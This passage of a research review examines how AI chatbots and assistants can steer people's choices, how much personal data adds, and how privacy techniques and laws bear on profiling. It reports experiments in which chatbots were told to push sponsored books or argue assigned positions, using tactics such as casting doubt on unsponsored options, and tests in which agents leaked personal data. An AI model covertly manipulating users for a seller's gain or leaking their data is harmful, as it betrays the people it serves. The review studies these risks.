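People using the search page picked sponsored books at close to the rate expected from random choice, about 20%, so the page barely influenced them. Moving to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to sell made a large one. The two tactics most closely linked to success were adding caveats about the unsponsored books and describing those books flatly, neither of which requires any knowledge of the shopper.

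The labels reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The labelled and unlabelled versions also ran a few weeks apart, so this comparison is less reliable than the others. More than half of the shoppers who knew that the chatbot would promote some of the books still chose a promoted one, which counts against the view that informed choice is enough protection. Hiding the chatbot's aim made it less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books almost twice as often as they did with the search page, and hardly anyone could say which books it had promoted.

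Personal data played only a small part. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so the system was not matching products to people. The chatbot still learned whatever readers told it about their tastes, and it used a tactic that the researchers call personalisation far more often for sponsored books than for others. Readers were also more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot used this tactic more. But the models decided when to use it, so the readers who told them the most about their tastes may also have been the easiest to persuade.

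The stakes were also low. About two-thirds of participants took a dollar instead of their book, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. People who care so little about a book may be easy to redirect, and Tomek would probably think harder about a mattress. But the readers the chatbot had steered were about as likely to keep their books as everyone else, and only about 5 percentage points fewer kept them after the researchers revealed the sponsorship.

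A chatbot with a sales target and no stored user profile redirected nearly 39 more choices in every 100 than a search page did. A law that banned only stored profiles would do almost nothing to prevent this kind of steering.

### What personal facts add to an argument

A debate experiment seemed to show that personal data made AI much more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant faced either another person or GPT-4. Some of these opponents received data on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

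When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated an uninformed human. But this compares a machine that has personal data with a person who has none. GPT-4 without the facts had odds 21.9% higher than the same human opponents, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of the facts themselves is the ratio of the two:

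1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.49

The personal facts raised the odds that people moved towards GPT-4 by about 49%. The paper originally reported this increase as statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, reported a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 2.9% to an increase of 127.6%. If 30 in every 100 people moved towards GPT-4 without the facts, the best estimate with them is 39, but anything from 29 to 49 would fit the data. The study is no longer clear evidence that personal data helps, but it doesn't show that the data is useless.

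A much larger experiment found a real but tiny benefit. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. The first added the participant's opinion, and their reasons for it, to the model's instructions. The second trained models on conversations accompanied by these details and nine more, such as age and party. The third used a separate model, which was given the same details, to choose the most promising reply.

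On average, personal data moved people's opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using it added more than 1 point. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.60. This one change added about five times as much as personal data did. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so for political chatbots, false claims look like a more urgent problem than profiling.

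An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that political messages GPT-4 tailored to readers' attributes were no more persuasive than its untargeted messages, which were already persuasive. The paper suggests that the best case for a policy may appeal to most people, or that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, point out that their experiment tested only one model and one way of instructing it, so other methods might do better.

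Experiments that match messages to psychological traits have found more benefit from personalisation. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven sub-studies with a total of 1,788 participants, in which ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched people's personality, political ideology or moral values. The effect appeared for both consumer products and climate appeals, and a single short prompt naming the trait was enough to produce it. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of such experiments, notes that the benefits of matching vary by trait and subject.

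*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* took ten real political adverts from Facebook and measured how far each was from a reader's personality. A language model scored how well each advert would appeal to people who are open to new experiences, and the readers answered a questionnaire about their own openness. The mismatch between them is

|z(reader's openness) − z(advert's openness)|

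where z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. A reader one standard deviation above average and an advert one below would have a mismatch of 2. The degree of mismatch helped to predict how persuasive readers found an advert, even after allowing for the effects of the reader's and the advert's own scores. But people's opinions of an advert may be a poor guide to whether it would change their behaviour.

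### Tailoring when people have to decide

Three experiments from 2026 asked people to do something closer to making a decision, and they disagree about whether tailoring helps.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports the clearest benefit from personal data. In the study, 240 American investors ranked three drug companies as investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4, and then ranked them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and there was no correct ranking. The researchers had assigned the model a ranking to argue for, whatever the participant thought.

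For half the participants, the AI linked its arguments to their circumstances and values, such as their job, income, household and wish for something that lasts. These participants had about twice the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking, and 59.2% of them changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The researchers separately varied the AI's style, so that an extravert might get exclamation marks and emojis, but this had no reliable effect on the rankings.

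The participants noticed when the arguments used their circumstances but didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or correct. A company that checked for undue influence by asking customers whether they trusted the assistant would therefore have missed it.

However, tailoring did not affect how likely people said they were to invest. The gap between the AI's first and last choices shifted in the AI's favour by 27.4 points without the personal arguments and by 27.6 points with them. No one had to invest any money, so it is unclear which of the two measures better predicts what people would do.

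Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found almost the opposite. They told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city planning a flood barrier, where experts recommended setting aside a risk budget for the project. GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, using the same prewritten arguments for everybody. In some versions it explained the arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and in some its tone was warm, with praise and emojis.

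The plain version reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either personal explanations or warmth made the AI about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, but a version with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. The differences between versions had no detectable effect on people's decisions. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

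The two experiments probably had different results because the personal facts were more relevant in one than in the other. Someone's age and income have some bearing on how they should invest, but a love of gardening has no bearing on whether a flood budget is too large. The flood assistant also said it would tailor its explanations to the person's background, which may have sounded like a sales technique. The researchers suggest that the extra analogies, which added about 21 words to each answer, may have diluted the arguments.

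Participants in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) could keep a real 10-cent bonus or share it among six cancer charities after reading an appeal from each. People or GPT-4.5 wrote the appeals and tailored some to readers of a particular age group, sex, political leaning and level of religiosity. In the first study, with 658 participants, the tailored appeals raised no more than the generic ones. In the second, with 642, they raised about a quarter of a cent more per appeal. The second study reused GPT-4.5's appeals from the first, so better tailoring by the AI can't explain the change. It may have come from the new human writers, the new readers or chance.

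In *Tailored to you*, Google DeepMind followed 992 people for five days as they asked an assistant for advice about relationships. One version of the assistant had summaries of their earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. The personal data did not make people feel closer to the assistant, or accept more of its impossible suggestions when they had to come up with new uses for a household object.

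After the first day, people were less inclined to follow advice from either personalised version. But the version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise probably put people off more than the data did. Over the following days, people's disclosure of personal information increased faster with the memory version than with the version that had no data. This finding was exploratory and needs repeating. If it is replicated, personalisation could strengthen steering indirectly, by encouraging people to supply more data. The assistant had nothing to sell, though, so the trial provides little evidence about whether a profile would help a company sell someone a product.

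Here are the main experiments that tested what personal data adds:

| Experiment | People | Personal data | Compared with | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | 900 | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without the facts | Odds of agreeing more with the opponent | +48.7%, possibly chance |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Opinions, reasons and up to nine other details | AI persuasion without the data | Opinion on a 100-point scale | +0.43 points |
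| Matz and colleagues | 1,788 | Psychological traits | Non-personalised messages | Influence of the message | Higher with tailoring |
| *Tailored to you* | 992 | Past conversations or a questionnaire | An assistant with neither | Closeness and over-reliance | None detected |
| Caffier and colleagues, first study | 658 | Age, sex, politics, religiosity | Generic appeals | Share of bonus per appeal | None detected |
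| Caffier and colleagues, second study | 642 | Age, sex, politics, religiosity | Generic appeals | Share of bonus per appeal | 13.7% against 11.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, arguments | 240 | Circumstances and values | The same AI without them | Changed their ranking | 59.2% against 35.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, style | The same 240 | Personality scores | A flat style | Changed their ranking | 53.3% against 40.8%, possibly chance |
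| Yazan and colleagues | 407 | Job, studies or hobbies | The same arguments in a plain style | Loss of confidence in experts | About 7 points less |

### Why the results differ

Personal data often adds little, partly because AI is already persuasive without it. A conversation also reveals a lot about a person. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, perhaps partly because a chatbot can answer the objections a person raises. In the investment experiment, even the version without a profile had access to participants' initial rankings of the companies and their reasons. In these studies, "non-personalised" usually means that the AI had no stored profile, though it may still have had access to what the person had just said.

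The type of data also matters. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, a review, describes an "identification-customization" challenge, in which the persuader has to work out what persuades a person and then write a message to suit. Language models have made the writing easy, but six demographic facts may not reveal what persuades someone. Yazan and colleagues cite an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring a message to someone's demographics shouldn't help if those demographics matter little to that person.

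None of the experiments in the table gave the AI months of data on a person's purchases, movements or sleep. The small effects in political experiments are therefore weak evidence about what a home assistant could do with three weeks of data from Tomek's bedroom. Such data might show what he needs and when he is too tired to think clearly, neither of which can be inferred from his age or political party.

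A richer profile also gives the system more chances to be wrong, and mistakes can be costly. In the second donation study, readers rated GPT-4.5's generic appeals at 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its correctly tailored ones at 4.93, and the ones written for a different kind of person at 4.55. If a company had the wrong profile for a fifth of its readers, its average rating would be

0.8 × 4.93 + 0.2 × 4.55 = 4.85

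which is lower than if it had sent everybody the generic appeal. This exaggerates the risk somewhat, because the researchers deliberately used profiles that were wrong about almost everything, whereas a real company might get only someone's religion wrong.

Studies also measure different outcomes. A strongly held political opinion may be harder to shift than a choice between two unfamiliar novels. Even within one experiment, tailoring can affect one outcome and not another. Tailored arguments made investors more likely to change their rankings but had no effect on how likely they said they were to invest. In the flood experiment, tailoring affected people's confidence in the experts but had no detectable effect on their decisions. Most of these studies did not measure sales, which are what a company that earns commission cares about.

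A very small effect can still be worth a lot to a company. Suppose profiles raise the share of customers who buy the second mattress by 0.4 percentage points. Each customer then has a 1 in 250 chance of buying something they otherwise wouldn't have bought. If the company has a million customers and earns £40 on each sale, the profiles bring in an extra £160,000. A company might therefore have good reason to keep profiles that hardly affect most of the people in them.

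The biggest gap in the evidence may be that these experiments tested the wrong use of personal data. They mostly fixed what the AI would argue for, and varied how it made the case. A home assistant can also choose which product to show, to whom and at what time. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 customers sleep badly. If they see a mattress offer, 10% of them will buy, compared with 1% of the others. The company has room for 100 offers:

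random customers: 10 × 0.10 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9 sales

poor sleepers only: 100 × 0.10 = 10 sales

The profiles increase sales fivefold without making the offer any more persuasive. This could be good service, since people who sleep badly may well want a new mattress. It is more worrying if the company uses the same profiles to find people who will accept a bad deal. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* acknowledges that matching sponsored products to shoppers could plausibly have stronger effects than its random choice of books did.

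Most of these experiments lasted one session. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Daily suggestions over several years might have a growing effect, or people might learn to ignore them, and five days of relationship advice is too short a test to show which is more likely.

### Surroundings that respond to the body

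Rosenberg's imagined glasses would read a wearer's reactions and keep adjusting their approach. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested a simple version of this loop. The 24 participants each wore a virtual reality headset and had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the system received data on how much their heart rate and pupil size varied while they listened and replied. Participants didn't know about this until halfway through.

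Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, they moved towards its position in 53% of conversations with the data and 26% of those without. After the researchers told them about the sensing, the gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points. The gap in attitude change did not clearly shrink, but a study of 24 people could easily miss such a reduction.

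The effect cannot all be credited to the heart and eye data, because the version with the data also had extra instructions to infer the participant's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt. Only 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% for the other version, so it may just have sounded more certain.

In a preliminary test, Wei and colleagues separated the data from the instructions, but they measured only whether the chatbot seemed to adapt to emotion. Four judges saw signs of this in 99.6% of judgements when the chatbot had both the data and the instructions, 15.1% with only the instructions, and 2.8% with only the data. This shows that the two together changed what the chatbot said, but not that it identified anyone's feelings correctly. A better comparison would give the chatbot the same instructions but another person's pulse. If that worked equally well, the wearer's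 own data would be adding nothing.

### Dark patterns, robots and shops

Other research on surroundings examines dark patterns, designs that push users into choices they did not intend. In *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios* (2025), Meinhardt, Demharter and colleagues showed 74 people videos of a walk through the German city of Augsburg, as if seen through mixed reality glasses. Twelve of the 13 videos contained a dark pattern, such as slipping a product into the wearer's shopping cart. Compared with the video without one, all four types of dark pattern made people less comfortable, more resistant to the pressure and less willing to use such glasses.

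These results show that people dislike obvious tricks, which might discourage a company from using them. But the participants watched the videos at home and had nothing to buy, so the study could not measure whether the tricks worked. The videos also weren't tailored to anyone.

Meinhardt and colleagues cite an experiment in which more people agreed to share personal data when augmented reality menus appeared behind real objects, such as a street light. In another study they cite, people tended to trust what an augmented reality device displayed about someone over what that person told them. Both studies suggest that virtual additions to a real scene can influence people, but neither effect depends on knowing anything about the person being influenced. According to a review that Meinhardt and colleagues quote, most studies of dark patterns in extended reality are based on hypothetical future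 scenarios.

The evidence on robots has a similar limitation. The studies that Andriella and colleagues cite compare robots with computers, virtual characters or smart speakers, so they test the effect of a physical body. To learn what personal data adds, researchers would need to compare a robot that stores data about a customer with the same robot without that data.

Rosenberg's boldest predictions are about shops and virtual spaces, where he imagines aisles that grow brighter for particular customers. None of the experiments described above rearranged a shop, a home or a virtual store to suit someone's profile and then counted what they bought. The book experiment comes closest to a real shop, but it changed only the conversation and the order of the results.

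### How little comes from everyday life

There is little field evidence on personalised steering, and most of it concerns messages. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which advertising matched to people's inferred personality increased clicks and purchases. They also cite a review of 57 studies of printed health materials, in which tailoring to readers' characteristics and behaviour helped to change their health habits. These findings are a good reason not to treat the null results from political chatbots as conclusive. But they may not carry over to a home assistant, which, unlike a leaflet, can observe a person and try again. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* also notes that real-world studies of persuasion often find only modest effects that depend on the context.

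The Ontario thermostat trial took place in people's homes, and its system greatly reduced the use of air conditioning. However, the system controlled the equipment directly, with the customers' agreement, so it did not have to change what anyone wanted.

A company could test the effect of profiles on its own customers by randomly choosing half of its households, stopping the shopping screen in those homes from reading the profile, and leaving everything else the same. It would then compare what people in the two groups bought, what they returned and whether they were still happy with their purchases a year later. If 2% of households buy a mattress without profiling and 2.2% buy one with it, the company would need about 80,000 households in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few university researchers could recruit 160,000 homes, but Amazon or Google could run the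 test with a small fraction of their customers.

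## Whether systems can personalise well with less data

A company could stop the kitchen screen from reading Tomek's profile, but the company would still need some data about him to heat his room at the right time. People who want limits on data collection think the assistant could work with far less data than it collects. Researchers have tested similar claims by removing data from a system and measuring how much its performance drops.

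### Measuring what is "necessary"

European law limits companies to the data they need but doesn't say how to work out what that is. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) suggests choosing a measure of quality, cutting the data as far as possible without quality dropping by more than a set amount, and counting what is left as necessary. A company could apply this test to its users on average or to each user separately. If 95 of 100 users lose nothing and the other five get recommendations that are 20% worse, the average loss is only 1%. With a limit of 5%, the company would pass the test on average but fail it for those five users.

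The researchers tried this on about 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films on a scale from 0.5 to 5. For 30% of these people, the system was given only some of their ratings and had to predict others. One method looked for people with similar tastes, and the other described people and films by a set of hidden traits. With 15 randomly chosen ratings per person, the typical error rose from 0.915 to 0.963 for the first method and from 0.818 to 0.828 for the second. These increases are small given that the system lacked 79% of the data on average.

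Accuracy depends on which ratings the system keeps. When the second method was given only each person's favourite film, its error was 0.886. With their 15 favourites the error was 0.999, probably because the system had a lot of data about what they liked most and none about what they liked least.

Some individuals lost much more than average. The effect varied most among people who had rated few films and people with unusual tastes. People who started with the most accurate predictions tended to lose the most, which seems to contradict Biega and colleagues' suggestion that users whom the system already serves badly would suffer most. For the first method, the traits they examined explained at most about 10% of the differences between people, so a company would struggle to predict who would lose out.

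The system learned from the other 70% of users, who kept all their ratings. So the experiment shows that some people can share little if many others share a lot. Porat and Strahilevitz would similarly ask some households to study the options on everyone else's behalf.

In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) looked for the smallest history that would work for each person, rather than keeping the same number of items for everyone. They tested two recommenders on records of films and songs. To keep 98% of its original quality, the stronger recommender needed between 49% and 67% of people's histories, depending on the dataset, and the simpler one needed between 16% and 49%. To keep all of its original quality, the stronger recommender needed at least 97.8% of the data, and the simpler one at least 88.2%.

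A company that chose a recommender requiring a lot of data and refused to accept any loss could therefore say truthfully that it needed nearly everything. Leysen and colleagues point out that such choices in effect define what is necessary, and that it is unclear how anyone should make them. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes a better starting point for AI assistants, which is to ask what data the user's request requires instead of what the company's stated purpose requires. However, it lists working out what a request in ordinary language requires as an unsolved problem.

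To find the smallest histories the way Leysen and colleagues did, a company also has to collect the full data before it can discover that it didn't need all of it. Their best method for strict targets started with everything a person had watched or heard and removed one item at a time as long as quality held up. This took around 6,000 test runs per person on the Netflix data with the stronger recommender. A company could do this with volunteers and then collect less from everybody else, but the right amount differed a lot even between people with equally long histories.

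### Less data is not always safer

Cutting the amount of data doesn't reduce the risk by the same proportion. One calendar entry for a sleep clinic reveals much more about a person than a year of readings from the hall light.

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, measured how well models perform when companies train them on less data. They could remove more than 80% of a set of bank customers' records and lose only 2% in accuracy. But when they cut a collection of handwritten digits to about a fifth of its size, an attacker could still match nearly every reduced image to its original. The attacker already had the complete originals, which most attackers would not, so the result is close to a worst case.

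The researchers also found that no single set of data was necessary. They cut the bank records to a quarter of their size in five separate runs with different random settings, and no two results shared more than about 26% of their contents. A company could therefore choose the version that exposes people least. In the digits test, preferring to remove the details that varied most between records cut the risk of re-identification by more than half, with no further loss of accuracy. A company that only counts its records would miss this improvement.

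### What a language model needs to see

People often tell chatbots more than the task requires. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) took real messages full of personal details and searched for the most heavily edited version that still produced an acceptable answer. Each detail could be kept, made vaguer (a city's name might become "a city in the US") or replaced with a placeholder. Software put the real details back into the answer afterwards.

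In everyday requests, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the details and needed only 5.7% unchanged. The smallest model in the test needed 69.7% unchanged. This creates a privacy trade-off, because the models that need the least data usually run on a company's servers, while small models need more but can run on the user's own device, where sharing the details is less risky.

The models were poor at identifying which details they needed. When Zhou and colleagues asked them to choose, they tended to make details vaguer where removing them would have worked just as well. The search did better, but it evaluated each edited message by comparing the model's answer with its answer to the full message, so the model had already received all the details. This makes the search useful for measuring oversharing but poorly suited to preventing it.

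Most of those details were also incidental. A chatbot can help someone write a letter without knowing their real name, but it can't choose a mattress to suit a bad sleeper without knowing that they sleep badly. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (Hayashi and Shin, 2026) tested the harder case, where the personal detail matters to the request, using 180 multiple-choice questions about invented users with long chat histories. In each question, one of four replies suited the user best. The study gave two models either the whole history or the sentences most similar to the user's latest request.

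With about 5% of the text, Claude Opus 5.5 got 54.4% of the questions right, the same as with the full history. GPT-5.6-terra got 40.6%, compared with 43.3% with the full history. Given only the passage that revealed the relevant preference, about 1% of the text, both models scored 15.6 points higher than with the full history, so the rest of the history apparently lowered their accuracy.

This is good evidence against the idea that more data always means better tailoring, although the users were invented and the best score was only 70%. It is weaker evidence that companies could store less data, because the software picked its 5% from the complete history, and nobody could have known in advance which sentence would be needed to answer a future question. Even with the complete history, the software found part of the relevant passage for only 61% of the questions.

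Shortening the history also created a new privacy problem. In 30 of the questions, the user had mentioned a preference and later asked the assistant to forget it. Accuracy on these questions was 16.7 points lower with the selected sentences than with the full history, and 33.3 points lower with a summary. If Tomek said in March that he slept badly and in May told the assistant to forget it, the software might retrieve the first sentence and leave out the second. Hayashi and Shin conclude that a request to forget has to change the stored history itself.

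In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a system that gives a model a person's records one at a time and stops when another wouldn't help enough to justify including it, sometimes before using any. It beat methods that always supply a fixed number of records on all six tasks the researchers tried. During training, they checked whether a person's own record helped more than a similar record from somebody else. They wanted better and cheaper answers, but the same check could serve as a privacy test, because a company can't claim to need a person's record if a stranger's works just as well.

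Jiang and colleagues trained a model to keep a compact written memory of each user, and it personalised better than leading models while using a sixteenth of the text. But a shorter profile can still be intimate. Most people would find the description "poor sleeper" more sensitive than three weeks of sensor logs.

### Keeping data in the flat

The assistant could process Tomek's data on a device in the flat and send nothing to the company. A breach of the company's servers would then expose nothing about his nights, and the company would have no log to sell or hand over. But Ruth could still read the profile if it sat under her account, and draw conclusions from the kitchen screen. The company would also control the software and could change the arrangement in an update, as Amazon did when it withdrew local processing of voice commands on some Echo speakers.

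Many tasks are too hard for a small device, so a compromise is to filter the data locally and send only what a larger model needs. In *MINIM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a filter for AI agents, which operate apps and websites on a user's behalf. An agent helping with an email might also receive a notification containing a login code. The filter scores everything on the screen for how sensitive it is and how much the task needs it. It removes what the task doesn't need, hides the sensitive parts of what remains, and passes on the rest.

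In 662 test cases, the filter cut the leakage of irrelevant sensitive information to 10.1% of what it would have been with the whole screen visible. It kept about 95% of the important items and more than 99% of the important buttons and other controls. Yu and colleagues planted the sensitive information themselves, and they measured whether the right items stayed visible, not whether an agent then finished the task. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the device, and they leave open how much an agent could piece together over many steps.

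A separate filter looks wiser than relying on the agent to withhold personal data. *Capable but Careless* (2026) reports that 12 of 15 agents leaked personal data in more than half of its scenarios, and that some of the most capable agents were among the worst. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so agents probably leak less often in everyday use.

### Learning from many homes without collecting their logs

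A new assistant will guess Tomek's waking time better if it has learned from other people's. In federated learning, devices help to train a shared model by sending changes to the model instead of raw data. Each assistant in a block of flats might start with the same model, train it overnight on its own household's records, and send back only the adjustments. If the adjustments from three flats would change one of the model's numbers by +2, −1 and +5, the company applies the average, +2, and sends the new model to every assistant.

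In federated learning, the company never receives the motion logs, but a flat's adjustment to the shared model can still reveal something about the household. If only one flat has anybody awake at three in the morning, its adjustment may look quite unlike the others. Encryption can help by letting the company see only the total of the adjustments, not each flat's contribution, though this works better with 10,000 flats than with three. The shared model may also retain traces of an unusual household, which is one reason engineers combine federated learning with deliberate noise.

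### Deletion and coarser sensors

Some measures, such as deleting old data, need no advanced mathematics. If the company deletes motion records after 14 days, a thief who breaks in after three years gets 14 nights of records instead of 1,095. The heating would work almost as well, since last week's hours are usually a better guide to tomorrow than last year's, though it might have to relearn Tomek's winter habits every November. The time limit also has to cover conclusions drawn from the records, such as "poor sleeper".

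A company can also record less detail. *Configurable Per-Query Data Minimization for Privacy-Compliant Web APIs* (2022) notes that, according to the European Data Protection Board, minimisation covers the level of detail as well as the volume of data. A motion sensor produces 1,440 readings a day if it reports every minute and 48 if it reports every half hour. If the radiator takes half an hour to warm the room, the coarser sensor may do nearly as well. It would hide a two-minute trip to the bathroom, but a half-hour block marked "active" at three every morning would still suggest that Tomek sleeps badly.

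Coarser sensors have two advantages over the other safeguards. Future software can't recover detail that the sensors never recorded, and the sensors protect Dalia without her having to find a setting or even know that the assistant exists.

### A worked example of noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's data changes a published result only slightly. Systems usually achieve it by adding random noise. One of the oldest methods is randomised response, which survey researchers devised for asking embarrassing questions.

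Suppose an electricity company wants to know how many of 10,000 homes have somebody in at noon. Each home's assistant tosses a virtual coin. If it lands heads, the assistant reports the truth. If it lands tails, the assistant tosses again and reports "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. Each report therefore has a 75% chance of being true.

If 40% of homes are occupied, the company can expect these reports:

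occupied homes saying yes: 4,000 × 0.75 = 3,000

empty homes saying yes: 6,000 × 0.25 = 1,500

That makes 4,500 yeses, or 45%. The company knows how the coins work, so it can correct for them. The share saying yes is always 0.25 plus half the true share, which gives

(0.45 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 0.40

The company's estimate is usually within about two percentage points of the true figure, even though a quarter of the individual reports are wrong. A "yes" from Tomek's flat raises the probability that somebody is in from 40% to 67%, so a single report is not reliable evidence of whether the flat is occupied.

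The strength of the protection depends on how much more likely a report is under one truth than under the other. Here an occupied home is three times as likely as an empty one to report "yes" (0.75 ÷ 0.25). The usual privacy parameter, ε, is the natural logarithm of that ratio, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If ε were zero, the report would reveal nothing.

If the company used the same reports to heat Tomek's flat, the heating would depend on whether he is home, which the noise hides. The company would get the answer wrong one day in four, and either heat an empty flat or leave him cold.

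Asking repeatedly doesn't solve this problem. If Tomek is always in at noon and his assistant tosses new coins each day, five reports could make "in" up to 3⁵ = 243 times as likely as "out". The company could then heat his flat properly, but only because he would have lost most of his protection. The assistant could instead toss the coins once and repeat the same answer every day. That would preserve the protection, but a quarter of homes would permanently have the wrong heating schedule.

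So this kind of noise suits questions about groups, such as how much electricity a district will need or what the default schedule for a new flat should be. A sensible design might use noisy reports to set the default and let each device adapt it at home, using accurate data that stays on the device. Yu and colleagues similarly point out that AI agents may need precise details that noise would distort. They add that encrypted computation protects data during processing but doesn't prevent a system from drawing sensitive conclusions from the data it receives.

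### Hiding movement in extended reality

Headsets are a harder case because they can't work without accurate tracking. Ibragimov and Ragan (2026), in *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?*, cite a study that linked more than four million recordings from over 55,000 players of the rhythm game Beat Saber to the right people with 94% accuracy. In their review, Ibragimov and colleagues sort 50 papers on defences by the point at which the defence acts:

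| Where it acts | Example | Protects against | Main cost | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sensing | Shoes that change how you walk, or something that obscures the eye tracker | The headset's maker and everyone after it | Discomfort, effort and less precise tracking | 3 |
| In the live stream | Altering movements before apps and other users receive them | Apps and other users, but not the maker | Possible lag and less accurate control | 27 |
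| In stored records | Adding noise to recordings before releasing them | People who download the recordings | Too late for anyone who saw the original | 20 |

Only the first kind helps a user who doesn't trust the company that made the headset. Researchers have studied it least, which isn't surprising, since few people want a less comfortable experience.

There is also little evidence on usability. Of the 30 papers on defences that act before sensing or in the live stream, only 10 included a study with users. Researchers more often calculate how far a defence moves the recorded motion from the original, and assume that a smaller distance is better. Ibragimov and Ragan tested this assumption by showing 286 people altered Beat Saber recordings. They had changed the motion by 1 to 11 centimetres by adding jitter, smoothing the movements or reducing the number of frames.

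The distance helped to predict whether people would be willing to share a recording. But their own ratings, such as how inaccurate or delayed the movements looked and how much they trusted the defence, explained much more. This is partly expected, because someone who has just said they trust a defence is likely to say they would accept it. The participants also watched recordings rather than playing with the defence switched on. Ibragimov and Ragan sensibly recommend using both kinds of measure.

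A defence may also look stronger in a paper than it would be in practice. Twenty-six of the 50 papers tested only attackers who didn't know a defence was there. Attackers who know how the defence works do consistently better, for example by training on altered recordings or by using head movements instead of the disguised eye movements. Only five papers tested both kinds of attacker.

Most of these papers (42) are about hiding who somebody is. Eight cover behaviour, intentions and preferences, and only one covers mental and emotional states. Rosenberg's imagined glasses would need to detect the wearer's interest or tiredness but not their name, and there is hardly any evidence on whether these defences would prevent that detection.

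### A private profile can still serve a seller

Processing everything in the flat would not stop the assistant from ranking mattresses by commission. Every night, the company could send all its customers' assistants the same file listing its products and the commission on each. Tomek's assistant would combine that file with his local profile and choose what to show him. The company would receive an order for a mattress without ever finding out how he sleeps.

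Federated learning would not prevent this either. The assistants could jointly train a model to predict when people are most likely to tap on an offer, without any home sending its records to the company. If the model predicts that people are most likely to tap at half past three in the morning, every assistant can show offers then.

Differential privacy might even reassure people while the company learned how to sell to them. Suppose half a million homes see an offer at breakfast and another half a million see it at night, and someone taps on it in 2% of the first group and 4% of the second. Each assistant reports whether anyone tapped, using the coin method above. The noise would typically change the measured gap of two percentage points by only about 0.2 points, so the company would learn that the night works better. Each report would reveal little about the household it came from, but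 every household could start getting offers at night.

Data minimisation has the same weakness, because a company can choose commission as its measure of quality. It could then delete all of Tomek's colour and material preferences and keep only the fact that he sleeps badly, if that is what sells mattresses. In the earlier example with 1,000 customers, one yes-or-no fact about each was enough to increase sales fivefold.

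To avoid using heating data to sell products, the company would have to block the program that ranks mattresses from accessing the heating schedule, even when both are on the same device. An engineer could build that fairly easily, but the company would have little commercial reason to ask for it.

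## Which laws reach profiling and steering

A law could give the company a reason not to share the heating schedule with the shop. To compare laws, suppose Ruth and Tomek's flat were in Dublin, Seattle, London or Shanghai. In each city, the assistant logs Tomek's movements at night, labels him a "poor sleeper" and shows him the mattress that pays £40 in commission. Most privacy laws address the log, but fewer restrict the label, and they usually allow the assistant to show him the mattress.

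### Profiling under the GDPR

In Dublin, the GDPR applies to all three, since each uses Tomek's personal data. The company needs a lawful basis for the log and may collect only the data its stated purpose requires.

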